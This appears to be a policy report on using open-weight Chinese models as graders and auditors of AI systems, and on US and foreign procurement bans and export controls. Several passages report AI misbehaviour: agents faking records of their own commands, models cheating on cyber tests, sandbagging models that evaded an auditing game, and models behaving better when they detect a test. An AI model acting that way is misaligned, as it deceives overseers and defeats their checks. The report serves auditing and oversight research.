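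Sol also searched the transcripts for agents that had faked the record of their own commands. It found 96 cases but missed several others, including one by the agent that had set up the main message board.

Some readers in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected to the investigators' use of a model that had taken part in the attack. Others asked whether the investigators could have used Claude or an open-weight model instead. METR's report doesn't explain this. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had used GLM-5.2 to read its own logs.

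A self-hosted model would have read the transcripts much more slowly. By the end, OpenAI allowed the team 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read all the transcripts in about 16 minutes if they averaged five million tokens each. A single server reading 20,000 tokens a second (an assumed speed) would need nearly four days. But it could have reread a random sample of 100 transcripts in about seven hours. Comparing the two models' findings on that sample would have been an easy way to learn how much Sol's charitable reading had affected the results.

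### What open weights add

METR's investigators depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, the model used to read them and how fast it ran. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they acknowledge that this affected some wording and redaction decisions. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions. Hosting its own model would have removed one of these dependencies, but OpenAI would still have controlled the transcripts and could still have redacted the report.

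Self-hosting also helps auditors protect confidential material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes clean rooms, which are isolated computer systems where auditors can study such material with less risk of a leak. An auditor can install a downloaded model in a clean room.

A fixed version matters most when an auditor compares results over time. Every grader makes mistakes, but an auditor who has marked a sample by hand can correct for them. If a grader flags a share q of all answers, catches a share r of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

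true share of harmful answers = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a grader flags 6% of a chatbot's answers, and is known to flag 80% of harmful answers (r) and 2% of harmless ones (f). The true share of harmful answers is then about 5.1%. If the grader is a hosted model, and its provider releases an update before next year's audit that raises f to 4%, the new version will flag 7.9% of answers from the same chatbot. An auditor who still uses the old correction would wrongly report that harmful answers had risen to 7.6%. A downloaded grader can't change in this way, though the auditor should mark a new sample if the chatbot's answers become very different.

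An auditor can also study a model's internal activity, but only if the model being audited is open-weight. Running GLM, for example, doesn't reveal what happens inside Claude. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside evaluators of closed models get only black-box access, which means they can ask questions and read the answers but can't inspect the model. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends examining both a model's internal workings and its training data, but auditors usually lack the training data even when the model is open-weight.

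AISI names research that needs access to weights as one of the benefits of open models, and its Model Transparency team does some of this research. The team studies why AI systems are becoming harder to oversee, for example because they detect when someone is testing them. A 2026 AISI job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists experiments on open-weight models among the team's typical projects, along with probes and other methods for detecting misbehaviour that a model's answers don't reveal. Black, who works on the team, has posted about vLLM-Lens, an add-on for the vLLM model server that reads a model's internal activity 8 to 44 times faster than existing tools on a single chip.

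A study by AISI and the company Goodfire shows why access to open models is useful. The researchers compared two versions of the open model OLMo that differed only in some additional training, a kind of comparison that outsiders can rarely make with closed models. According to Bharadwaj, the researchers found that newer open-weight models more often mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

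Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee that a check will succeed. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI had one team train models to underperform deliberately in tests. A second team tried to identify them among ten models but couldn't do so reliably. Several methods that read the models' internal activity looked promising, but only when the researchers tried them afterwards and already knew which models were underperforming on purpose. Training a suspect model on a single correct example brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too.

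### Models made for sorting content

Some companies publish open-weight models specifically for this work. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The user supplies a written policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The policy might be to flag any step in which an agent deletes a record it was told to keep. An auditor can change the policy by editing the text, whereas an ordinary classifier learns its policy from thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained when the policy changes.

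On OpenAI's own test, the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The scores are low partly because the model had to match the reference answer on several policies at once. If the test used five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. At that rate, the model would get about one answer in seven wrong, which is too many for a regulator to act on the model's answers without a human check.

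OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform publishes. In its own products, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look, and an auditor with one server could do the same.

Government testers also use models as graders. CAISI used them to judge whether GLM-5.2 had fully complied with malicious requests. AISI publishes tools for reading agents' logs. One, Transect, helps an evaluator check an interpretation against the original transcript. METR's investigators had found that kind of checking very difficult. When AISI reviewed logs of agents' attempts at its cyber tests in July, it found that every model had sometimes tried to cheat.

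### Auditors and the providers' terms

An auditor who hosts the grader still needs an account to test a closed system, and the account's terms may forbid the test. OpenAI's terms prohibit bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibits jailbreaking without its permission, but a thorough audit may require both.

Auditors risk losing their accounts when they test a company's AI model. In late 2023, the image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could reproduce scenes from films. In September 2024, OpenAI warned users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One of them, Marco Figueroa, managed a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI systems. He complained that the warning hindered his safety research.

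In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for researchers who test AI companies' systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers or close their accounts, and could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

A company's promise not to suspend researchers' accounts matters as much as its promise not to sue them. A copyright exemption would not restore a suspended account. In October 2024, American copyright officials rejected such an exemption for AI safety research, partly because they thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms.

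An auditor can attack a private copy of GLM-5.2 or train a grader on its answers, since its licence allows both. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this openness as a form of governance, because many outsiders can look for flaws and review each other's evaluations. But a regulator can't determine whether Claude is safe by testing GLM-5.2.

### Weak and biased graders

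The best open-weight models are usually less capable than the closed models they might have to check. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months across all subjects. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on CAISI's combined scale, so its odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times higher.

That figure doesn't measure how often V4 would miss GPT-5.5's misconduct. A deleted log file is easy to spot however clever the agent was, but noticing a subtle flaw deliberately left in encryption software may take as much skill as putting it there. An auditor should therefore plant known examples of the misconduct in question and count how many the grader finds. GLM-5.3's repeated rule-breaking in tests is another reason to try out a grader before trusting it.

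Graders can also be biased by the order of the answers and by which model wrote them. In a 2023 study, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two answers. When they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and an early Claude model gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. Those models are long out of date, but an auditor can still easily run each comparison in both orders and use a grader from a different company than the system under test. Using another company's grader may work less well if its developer trained it on that system's outputs.

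### Which checks would political slant distort?

Chinese models have a more specific bias toward Chinese Communist Party narratives. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives of this kind as American models. In one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

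Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 7% in English and 26% in Chinese when CAISI tested it that November. CAISI had expanded its questions by then, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Its 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the models an auditor would be likely to download now, included no such score.

Self-hosting doesn't remove all of this slant. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites one study that found censorship in locally run copies of DeepSeek-R1 and another that found party slogans in the model's answers about culture and tourism. The slant also affects answers about some foreign affairs. In an Estonian test described in *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, DeepSeek gave a vague answer to a question about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, and added that China had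 always supported peace.

Further training sometimes removes the slant. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the camps. But China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* found that some developers had struggled to remove official Chinese framing from models built on Chinese ones, so a buyer can't assume an adapted model is free of it.

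Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects oversight work, but the subjects involved suggest where to expect trouble.

| Oversight task | Likely distortion |
|---|---|
| Finding deleted logs, stolen passwords or faked commands | Little |
| Grading mathematics, programming or hacking tests | Little, unless the task mentions a sensitive group |
| Grading factual answers about Taiwan, Xinjiang or the war in Ukraine | Serious |
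| Classifying abuse of Uyghurs or Tibetans, or criticism of Beijing | Serious |
| Checking a news or teaching chatbot for Chinese propaganda | Serious, because the grader may repeat the same claims |

The exception for sensitive groups is based on CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for Tibetans and Uyghurs. A model used as a grader might likewise judge an agent's work differently when the customer is a Uyghur charity. An auditor can test for this by changing "Uyghur" to "Norwegian" in the same transcripts and comparing the grades. If the grades change, the auditor should use a different model for those cases. For court cases, it may be simpler to use a different model from the start, because the other side's lawyers will ask about the bias even if the case is about something unrelated, such as deleted logs.

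## Which procurement rules ban models from rival countries?

A Chinese model may suit the job but be illegal for a particular user to run. In the United States, this depends mainly on who the user is and which company made the model. As of early December 2026, federal law bars the military and its contractors from using DeepSeek's models and requires the intelligence agencies to remove its app. No federal statute bans GLM, Kimi or Qwen by name, and most private companies may use any of them.

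Several published summaries describe a much wider ban, so the wording of the law matters here.

### What section 1532 bans

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and its main provision on Chinese AI is section 1532. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, has the section's full text under the title *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

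Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices. The term means any AI, or successor AI, developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Hangzhou hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. It also includes AI from any organisation that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. The Secretary of Defense had 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to order the removal. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using covered AI in their work on Pentagon contracts.

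Congress treated other Chinese developers differently. Section 1532 defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as a maker or provider of AI that meets any one of these tests:

- It appears on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of restricted foreign parties.
- It appears on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list.
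- It has its legal home in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- One of those countries owns, controls or influences it, without safeguards that satisfy the Pentagon.

If a company meets a test and the Secretary determines that its AI poses a risk to national security, he must "consider issuing" guidance against that AI, but he doesn't have to issue it. If he does, contractors too must stop using the AI on Pentagon work, and the act gives them no further grace period.

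Z.ai meets at least two of the tests for a covered company. It is Chinese, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes that it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List under its older name, Zhipu. The Entity List is part of the Consolidated Screening List. Its GLM models therefore come from a covered company but are not covered AI, and the same is true of Kimi and Qwen. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published guidance that would change this, though it could have issued some privately.

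The broader summaries don't separate these two categories. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) both describe a ban on AI from all four countries. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* includes the company tests in the definition of covered AI. Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) does separate the categories, and the Act's text supports that reading. A contractor's lawyer might still advise against GLM, because guidance could arrive mid-contract.

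The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for four purposes: scientific research; testing, training or analysis needed for national security; counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations; and mission-critical functions. He must then take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk. Analysing a break-in at a weapons laboratory would probably qualify. However, the act sets no deadline for a decision, so a waiver could take longer than the analysis itself. Hugging Face finished its analysis within hours.

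### Where the text is unclear

Section 1532 applies to DeepSeek's AI in any form. Using the app breaks the rule, and so does running the weights on an isolated Pentagon server, even though no data could reach China from there.

Copies that somebody else has altered are harder to classify. In 2025, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. DeepSeek developed nearly everything else in the model, so a contractor should assume that the ban covers it. The case for applying the ban is weaker for a Llama model that an American company has trained on DeepSeek's answers, since none of its weights came from DeepSeek. The word "successor" doesn't help much because Congress didn't define it.

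It's also unclear how closely the use must relate to a contract. The ban covers use "with respect to the performance of a contract", so a contractor can use DeepSeek to write advertisements for a civilian product, but not to design a part for the Navy. The ban may or may not cover a security team that uses DeepSeek to protect a company network holding both projects.

Congress was stricter with Huawei. Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 defence act bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services that use Huawei or ZTE products as a "substantial or essential component". It also bars contracts with companies that use such equipment anywhere in their business, including in work unrelated to the government. Section 1532 has no equivalent of either rule, so contractors can comply with it more easily, but it does not specify what happens when a banned model is one part of a larger product.

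The ban also appears to leave out subcontractors, because it applies to a contractor "under a contract with the Department of Defense" and a subcontractor's agreement is with the main contractor. Freshfields still advises downstream suppliers to expect to certify that they comply. A false certificate could expose them to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from companies that knowingly deceive it.

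### Intelligence agencies

Section 6604 of the same act requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards mandating the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". The first version was due by 16 February 2026 and must include exceptions for national security and research. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* reproduces the text.

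The section's heading refers simply to "DeepSeek", but the definition is narrower. It clearly covers the phone app and probably the company's online service. A copy of the weights on an agency's own server is neither an app nor an online service in the ordinary sense, although an agency could call the software that runs it an application. The definition doesn't cover High Flyer's other companies or other Chinese developers.

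The rule applies to national security systems run by intelligence agencies, their contractors or anyone acting for them. These include systems for intelligence, code-breaking, military command and classified information, but not routine administration such as payroll. Several of these agencies, including the National Security Agency, are also part of the Pentagon, so section 1532 bans DeepSeek's weights there anyway.

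### Purchasing rules and state bans

In June 2026, the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) barred the department's buyers from making, renewing or extending contracts with Chinese military companies. The ban carries out part of section 805 of the fiscal 2024 defence act and covers goods, services and technology.

Alibaba is on the list and has sued. In July, a court gave it temporary relief from a related rule, which bars the Pentagon from dealing with firms whose lobbyists also work for Chinese military companies. The Pentagon told contracting officers to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every other purpose.

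A ban on contracts is hard to apply to a free download. The Pentagon can't buy Alibaba's cloud service, but a military laboratory that downloads Qwen pays Alibaba nothing and signs no purchase order. Alibaba or a cautious government lawyer could argue that accepting a licence is a contract for technology. The rest of section 805 takes effect in June 2027 and restricts buying listed companies' products through third parties, with an exception for components. It will then matter a good deal whether a base model counts as a component of the product built on it.

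The covering memos for the June and July rules list the laws those rules implement, but not section 1532. The Pentagon may have ordered its own staff to remove DeepSeek, but contractors still have no obvious standard clause explaining what they must check.

Civilian agencies have no comparable statute. NASA and several others told staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has drafted a broader contract clause. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the clause would go into all GSA contracts for AI and set terms for disclosure, data rights and security. The draft also called for "American AI systems", meaning ones developed and produced in the United States. It was still a draft in April and doesn't seem to have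 become final since.

US state bans mainly cover government devices. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from theirs within weeks of the app reaching the top of the American download charts (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). Texas later extended its ban to Alibaba and several smaller Chinese AI companies. These orders bind state employees and sometimes state contractors, so a private hospital in Houston can still run Alibaba's Qwen models.

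### What Congress has only proposed

The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the restrictions to every federal agency. Under the bill, a council of federal officials would publish a list of AI made by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies would have to stop using anything on it unless they got an exception. A bipartisan group introduced the Senate version, S. 2177, in June 2025. It was still in committee a year later, according to PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

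The defence act for fiscal 2027 is more likely to pass, because Congress treats it as essential business every year. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared versions from the full House and a Senate committee. Congress had still not finished the bill on 17 November, when *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged it to do so without new limits on AI chips.

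Nothing in the early drafts points to a wider model ban. The May summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a programme for reporting AI incidents, faster deployment of new models and an updated policy on autonomous weapons, but it covers only one subcommittee's share of the bill. Negotiators could still add a ban at the end.

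The newest proposals come from the two House committees' November report on Chinese models. Its 12 recommendations include barring those models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). The infrastructure proposal would matter most to defenders because it could apply to private power and water companies that have never sold anything to the government. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress turns them into law.

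| Measure | Status, early December 2026 | Self-hosted DeepSeek | Self-hosted GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532: Pentagon and its contractors | Law | Banned | Allowed unless the Secretary issues guidance |
| Section 6604: intelligence agencies | Law | Unclear | Not covered |
| GSA's AI clause: its AI contracts | Draft | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| No Adversarial AI Act: all federal agencies | Bill in committee | Would probably be banned | Would probably be banned |
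| House committees' report: federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommendation | Would be banned | Would be banned |

### Three cases

If an American retailer discovers an intruder and downloads GLM-5.2 to read its logs, no federal procurement rule applies, because the retailer isn't selling to the government. Z.ai is on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to the company, but downloading a published file isn't an export. The retailer should still check its contracts with customers and insurers, since some may forbid Chinese software.

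Self-hosting avoids a legal risk of sending the same logs to a Chinese developer's own service. A Justice Department programme restricts Chinese companies' access to large sets of Americans' sensitive personal data, and a retailer's logs might contain enough of that data to be covered.

Suppose the victim is a shipbuilder with a Navy contract, and an intruder has reached its drawings. The shipbuilder can't use DeepSeek without a waiver from the Secretary. Section 1532 allows GLM for now, but the Navy may have put stricter terms in the contract. Existing cybersecurity rules also apply to any machine that holds the Navy's sensitive but unclassified information, including the server running the model. Using an ordinary rented cloud server could break those rules, even with an American model such as Llama.

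Before any incident, the shipbuilder should ask its contracting officer in writing whether GLM is acceptable. The officer can say whether the contract allows it but can't waive section 1532. If the answer is no, the company will have time to prepare another model.

The rules are hardest to apply when an agency buys an American product built on a renamed Chinese model. If the model came from DeepSeek and the buyer is the Pentagon, the ban very probably applies despite the new name. If it came from Moonshot AI, as with Cursor's Composer 2, section 1532 doesn't ban it today. Even future guidance against Moonshot might not extend the ban to Composer 2, because Congress didn't say how much retraining turns one company's model into another's, and Cursor's maker could say that it had developed Composer 2 itself.

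A civilian agency could buy the same product without breaking any federal statute, and might never learn which model it contained. To protect itself, the agency can ask in the contract for the model's origin, which GSA's draft would require suppliers to disclose.

### Finding the model inside a product

An agency can ask the supplier for an "AI bill of materials", which the House committees recommend. This lists the models and other parts in a product. Even an honest supplier may give a wrong list, because it may not know where its models came from. For example, it may have bought a chatbot from a second company, which adapted it from a third.

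If the supplier hands over the weights, an engineer can compare them with public models. A simple measure treats the corresponding weights of two models, aᵢ and bᵢ, as two long lists:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is close to 1 when one model is a lightly retrained copy of the other, and usually close to 0 when the two were trained separately. The comparison requires models with the same design, and a supplier could defeat it by reordering the internal units, which also defeats some backdoor tests.

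Most products run on the supplier's servers, so the buyer never gets the weights. Asking the product which model it uses is unreliable, because models often learn other models' names from their training text. How the product splits text into tokens is a better clue. Each model family has its own vocabulary, so an unusual string may be four tokens in one family and seven in another. Matching token counts suggest that two models come from the same base model, though developers sometimes reuse a vocabulary when they train a new model from scratch.

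Distilled models are even harder to trace to their source. A model trained on GLM's answers may behave like GLM but contain none of its weights. To ban such models, lawmakers would have to rely on records of the training data, which few suppliers publish.

### What other governments ban

Rules outside the United States mostly concern DeepSeek, and many are about its app. Anyone who hosts the model themselves needs to know whether these rules also cover the weights.

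| Government | Who must comply | App and online service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Federal government bodies | Banned | Probably banned, as a "product" |
| Taiwan | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | Banned | Probably banned |
| South Korea | Ministries that blocked access; DeepSeek itself | Blocked on many office computers; new app downloads stopped for about two months in 2025 | Not covered |
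| Czechia | Public administration; critical infrastructure must treat it as a serious threat | Banned in public administration | The cyber agency's warning exempts isolated local use |
| Italy | DeepSeek itself | Ordered to stop processing Italians' data | Not covered |
| Germany (Berlin) | Apple and Google, as app stores | Regulator reported the app as illegal | Not covered |

Australia's Home Affairs Department issued its order in February 2025. It covers "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" on government systems and devices. The word "products" is broad enough to include a downloaded model, but the order doesn't mention weights.

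Taiwan's ban came a few days earlier, and its digital ministry gave data transfers to China as one reason. That reason doesn't apply to a model run on an isolated server. But Taiwan also has older restrictions on government use of Chinese technology products, so an agency that ran the weights locally would probably still break the rules.

Czechia distinguished most clearly between DeepSeek's services and its open models. In July 2025, its cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interfaces, but exempted the company's open models where users can inspect the code and run them locally with no contact with DeepSeek's servers. A Czech power company could therefore run an isolated copy of DeepSeek's weights without going against the warning, but an American defence contractor could not use the same copy on a contract.

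The Italian and German measures are based on privacy law, as was South Korea's pause on downloads, so none of them applies to someone who self-hosts the weights. Anyone who self-hosts must still follow privacy law when putting patients' records into the model.

China restricts foreign technology too. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must meet censorship and security requirements, and the government can block foreign services that don't comply. The rules exempt companies that use AI only internally, so a Chinese manufacturer could apparently self-host Llama, though a state-owned one would face pressure to choose a domestic model.

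Security software gets harsher treatment. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using products from more than a dozen American and Israeli security firms, including Palo Alto Networks and Check Point. The authorities were reportedly worried that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Americans raise the same concern about Chinese apps, and it applies more strongly to a connected security product than to a file of model weights.

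### Are the bans a good idea?

Supporters of a wider ban cite Huawei as a precedent. A House committee warned about the company's network equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee think the same thing is happening with AI models, and that the models will be harder to remove because engineers can't find a renamed file the way they can find a radio on a tower.

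Waiting does harm if the government is going to ban the models eventually. Smalley reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says companies and utilities will ignore security to save money. A water company bears only part of the damage if its systems fail, so it has too little reason to pay for a safer model.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker on the technical side. A mobile network carries other people's calls and needs regular updates from its supplier, who may also have remote access for repairs. A downloaded model on an isolated server has no such link to its developer, but a model running as an agent with internet access and administrator passwords is much closer to the Huawei case.

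The best argument for judging models by origin is that testing can't yet rule out a backdoor. If buyers can't inspect a model well enough, it makes sense to consider who made it and which government could pressure the developer. This argument is strong for software that controls weapons, where a single failure could be disastrous, but weaker for a model that reads old logs alongside a second model from another country.

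A ban also denies defenders a tool that attackers can still use. Several of South Korea's largest banks suffered break-ins in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Ministries in Seoul had blocked DeepSeek on their computers more than a year earlier, but such a block cannot stop a criminal who has a private copy. Under a ban, a contractor whose American provider refuses to analyse attack code could have less help defending against that attacker.

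Enforcement will also be difficult. Under the Huawei rules, suppliers declare whether they use banned equipment, and a Pentagon contracting officer may rely on a supplier's statement that it "does not" unless there is an independent reason to doubt it. This works tolerably for labelled hardware, but an AI supplier that traces its product back to Qwen and says so loses the sale, while one that never asked can keep it.

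Penalties help only if somebody is likely to discover the truth. If a supplier saves an amount c by using a banned model, and would pay a penalty F if caught, the ban deters a purely self-interested supplier when the chance of discovery d satisfies

d > c / F

If the saving is $200,000 and the penalty is $3 million, d has to exceed about 7%. Agencies might achieve that for a copied model if they could demand the weights, but it would be much harder for a distilled one. The False Claims Act also requires that the supplier knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so an honest mistake several companies down the chain would go unpunished.

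Congress has started on an alternative that doesn't depend on a model's origin. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI covering data poisoning, tampering and insider threats, and to apply them to contractors. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon must weigh these protections against how much they would slow AI down, and that Hegseth's AI strategy strongly favours speed. The standards could therefore be weak.

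Good procurement rules would cover dangers that a ban on Chinese models misses, such as an altered copy of Llama or an American AI agent with access to too many passwords. They could require isolated servers, checksums and read-only tools, all of which an inspector can verify. But inspectors could not certify that a model has no backdoor, so there is still a case for excluding particular developers' models from the most dangerous uses.

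Current American law is a rather crude compromise. It bans even an isolated copy of DeepSeek on a Pentagon contract but allows GLM-5.3 with open internet access, although GLM-5.3 is better at hacking and comes from a company on the Entity List. If the worry is espionage, the internet connection matters more than whether the model is DeepSeek. The Secretary could reduce the harm to defenders by deciding on waivers for named incident-response teams before a break-in, on condition that they run the model on an isolated machine.

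## What does it mean to depend on a rival's models, and what are the alternatives?

Self-hosting protects a user from losing the model it has, but the user still depends on the developer for the next one. If Z.ai stopped publishing weights, a hospital that runs GLM-5.2 would eventually have to choose between keeping an ageing model and switching to another developer's.

How much a model's age matters depends on the job. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four to seven months older, so by June 2027 it will be level with closed models that are 16 to 19 months old. That gap would soon matter in penetration testing. A model that reads logs might stay useful for years, because log formats change slowly and staff can give it the manuals for software it has never seen, although attackers would have newer tools.

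### Signs that supply could tighten

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August but let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It released the weights two weeks later under its own licence instead of the MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2. A company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue now needs a security review before it can offer the model to others as a service, according to the Chinese news item *GLM-5.3*. This rule doesn't affect a hospital that runs its own copy, but it does affect one that rents the model from Amazon, because Amazon needs the review.

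In November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. Alibaba also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing smaller ones, so this is less of a change than it seems. Still, developers that give away their best models need another way to pay for the next ones. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the long-term viability of their business strategies uncertain, so the supply of open-weight models could shrink even if Beijing doesn't order it.

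The Chinese government has also considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In July, three unnamed people told Reuters that commerce ministry officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such limits. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by The Straits Times, reports that the talks covered both open and closed models, but that any limits might apply only to future releases.

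On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of these technologies. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives the thresholds for large models, as described by an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ability that ranks in the world's top ten.

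Kimi K3 is over the size limit, at 2.8 trillion parameters according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. GLM-5.3 is far below it, at 753 billion. It is probably below the computing limit too, by a common rule of thumb for a model's initial training:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. With an N of 40 billion, GLM would need to train on about 417 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, and developers usually report training on tens of trillions. The top-ten test is harder to predict because it depends on whose ranking officials use.

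The draft would restrict the kind of access that better protects a security team's data. According to 第一财经's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026), a Chinese business news item, installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as exporting technology, but selling foreigners access to it through an app or online service would not. A foreign hospital could therefore keep sending its logs to China but might have more trouble getting a model to run locally.

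In an interview published by CCTV's news service (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that open-source releases would get licences almost automatically and that the rules would not cover technology already in the public domain. However, the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with it. Finding flaws is one of GLM-5.3's main strengths, and it is unclear whether the restriction would apply to a general-purpose model with that skill.

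The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The CCTV-linked account said in late October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could continue releasing models abroad. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the final rules don't seem to have appeared by early December.

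Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), he doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the platforms they would need and the best models require expensive hardware. He thinks officials would more plausibly act if open models became a hacking threat to China itself. The October draft's two entries on hacking technology fit that prediction.

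A complete cut-off looks unlikely while open models bring Chinese companies customers and prestige. A delay, or a ban on releasing the models that are best at hacking, seems more plausible. Either would affect malware analysts but make little difference to Airbnb.

### What switching costs

The House committees' November report has some of the best evidence on how hard it is to replace a Chinese model. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

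DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one model that is part of a larger system could take up to six months, Bot Mutiny reports, but DoorDash could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately.

These figures give only limited support to the chairmen's comparison with Huawei, whose equipment takes years and billions of dollars to remove. DoorDash had a reason to make switching sound easy, since it was answering lawmakers who disapproved of its suppliers. But neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so they have no agreement to break or equipment to remove.

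Most of the cost of switching models comes from what a company has built around the old one, such as instructions worded for it, software that reads its answers, and extra training on the company's own data. The company has to repeat that training on the new model, because adjustments to Qwen's weights don't work in Mistral's. It can reuse the training examples if it kept them.

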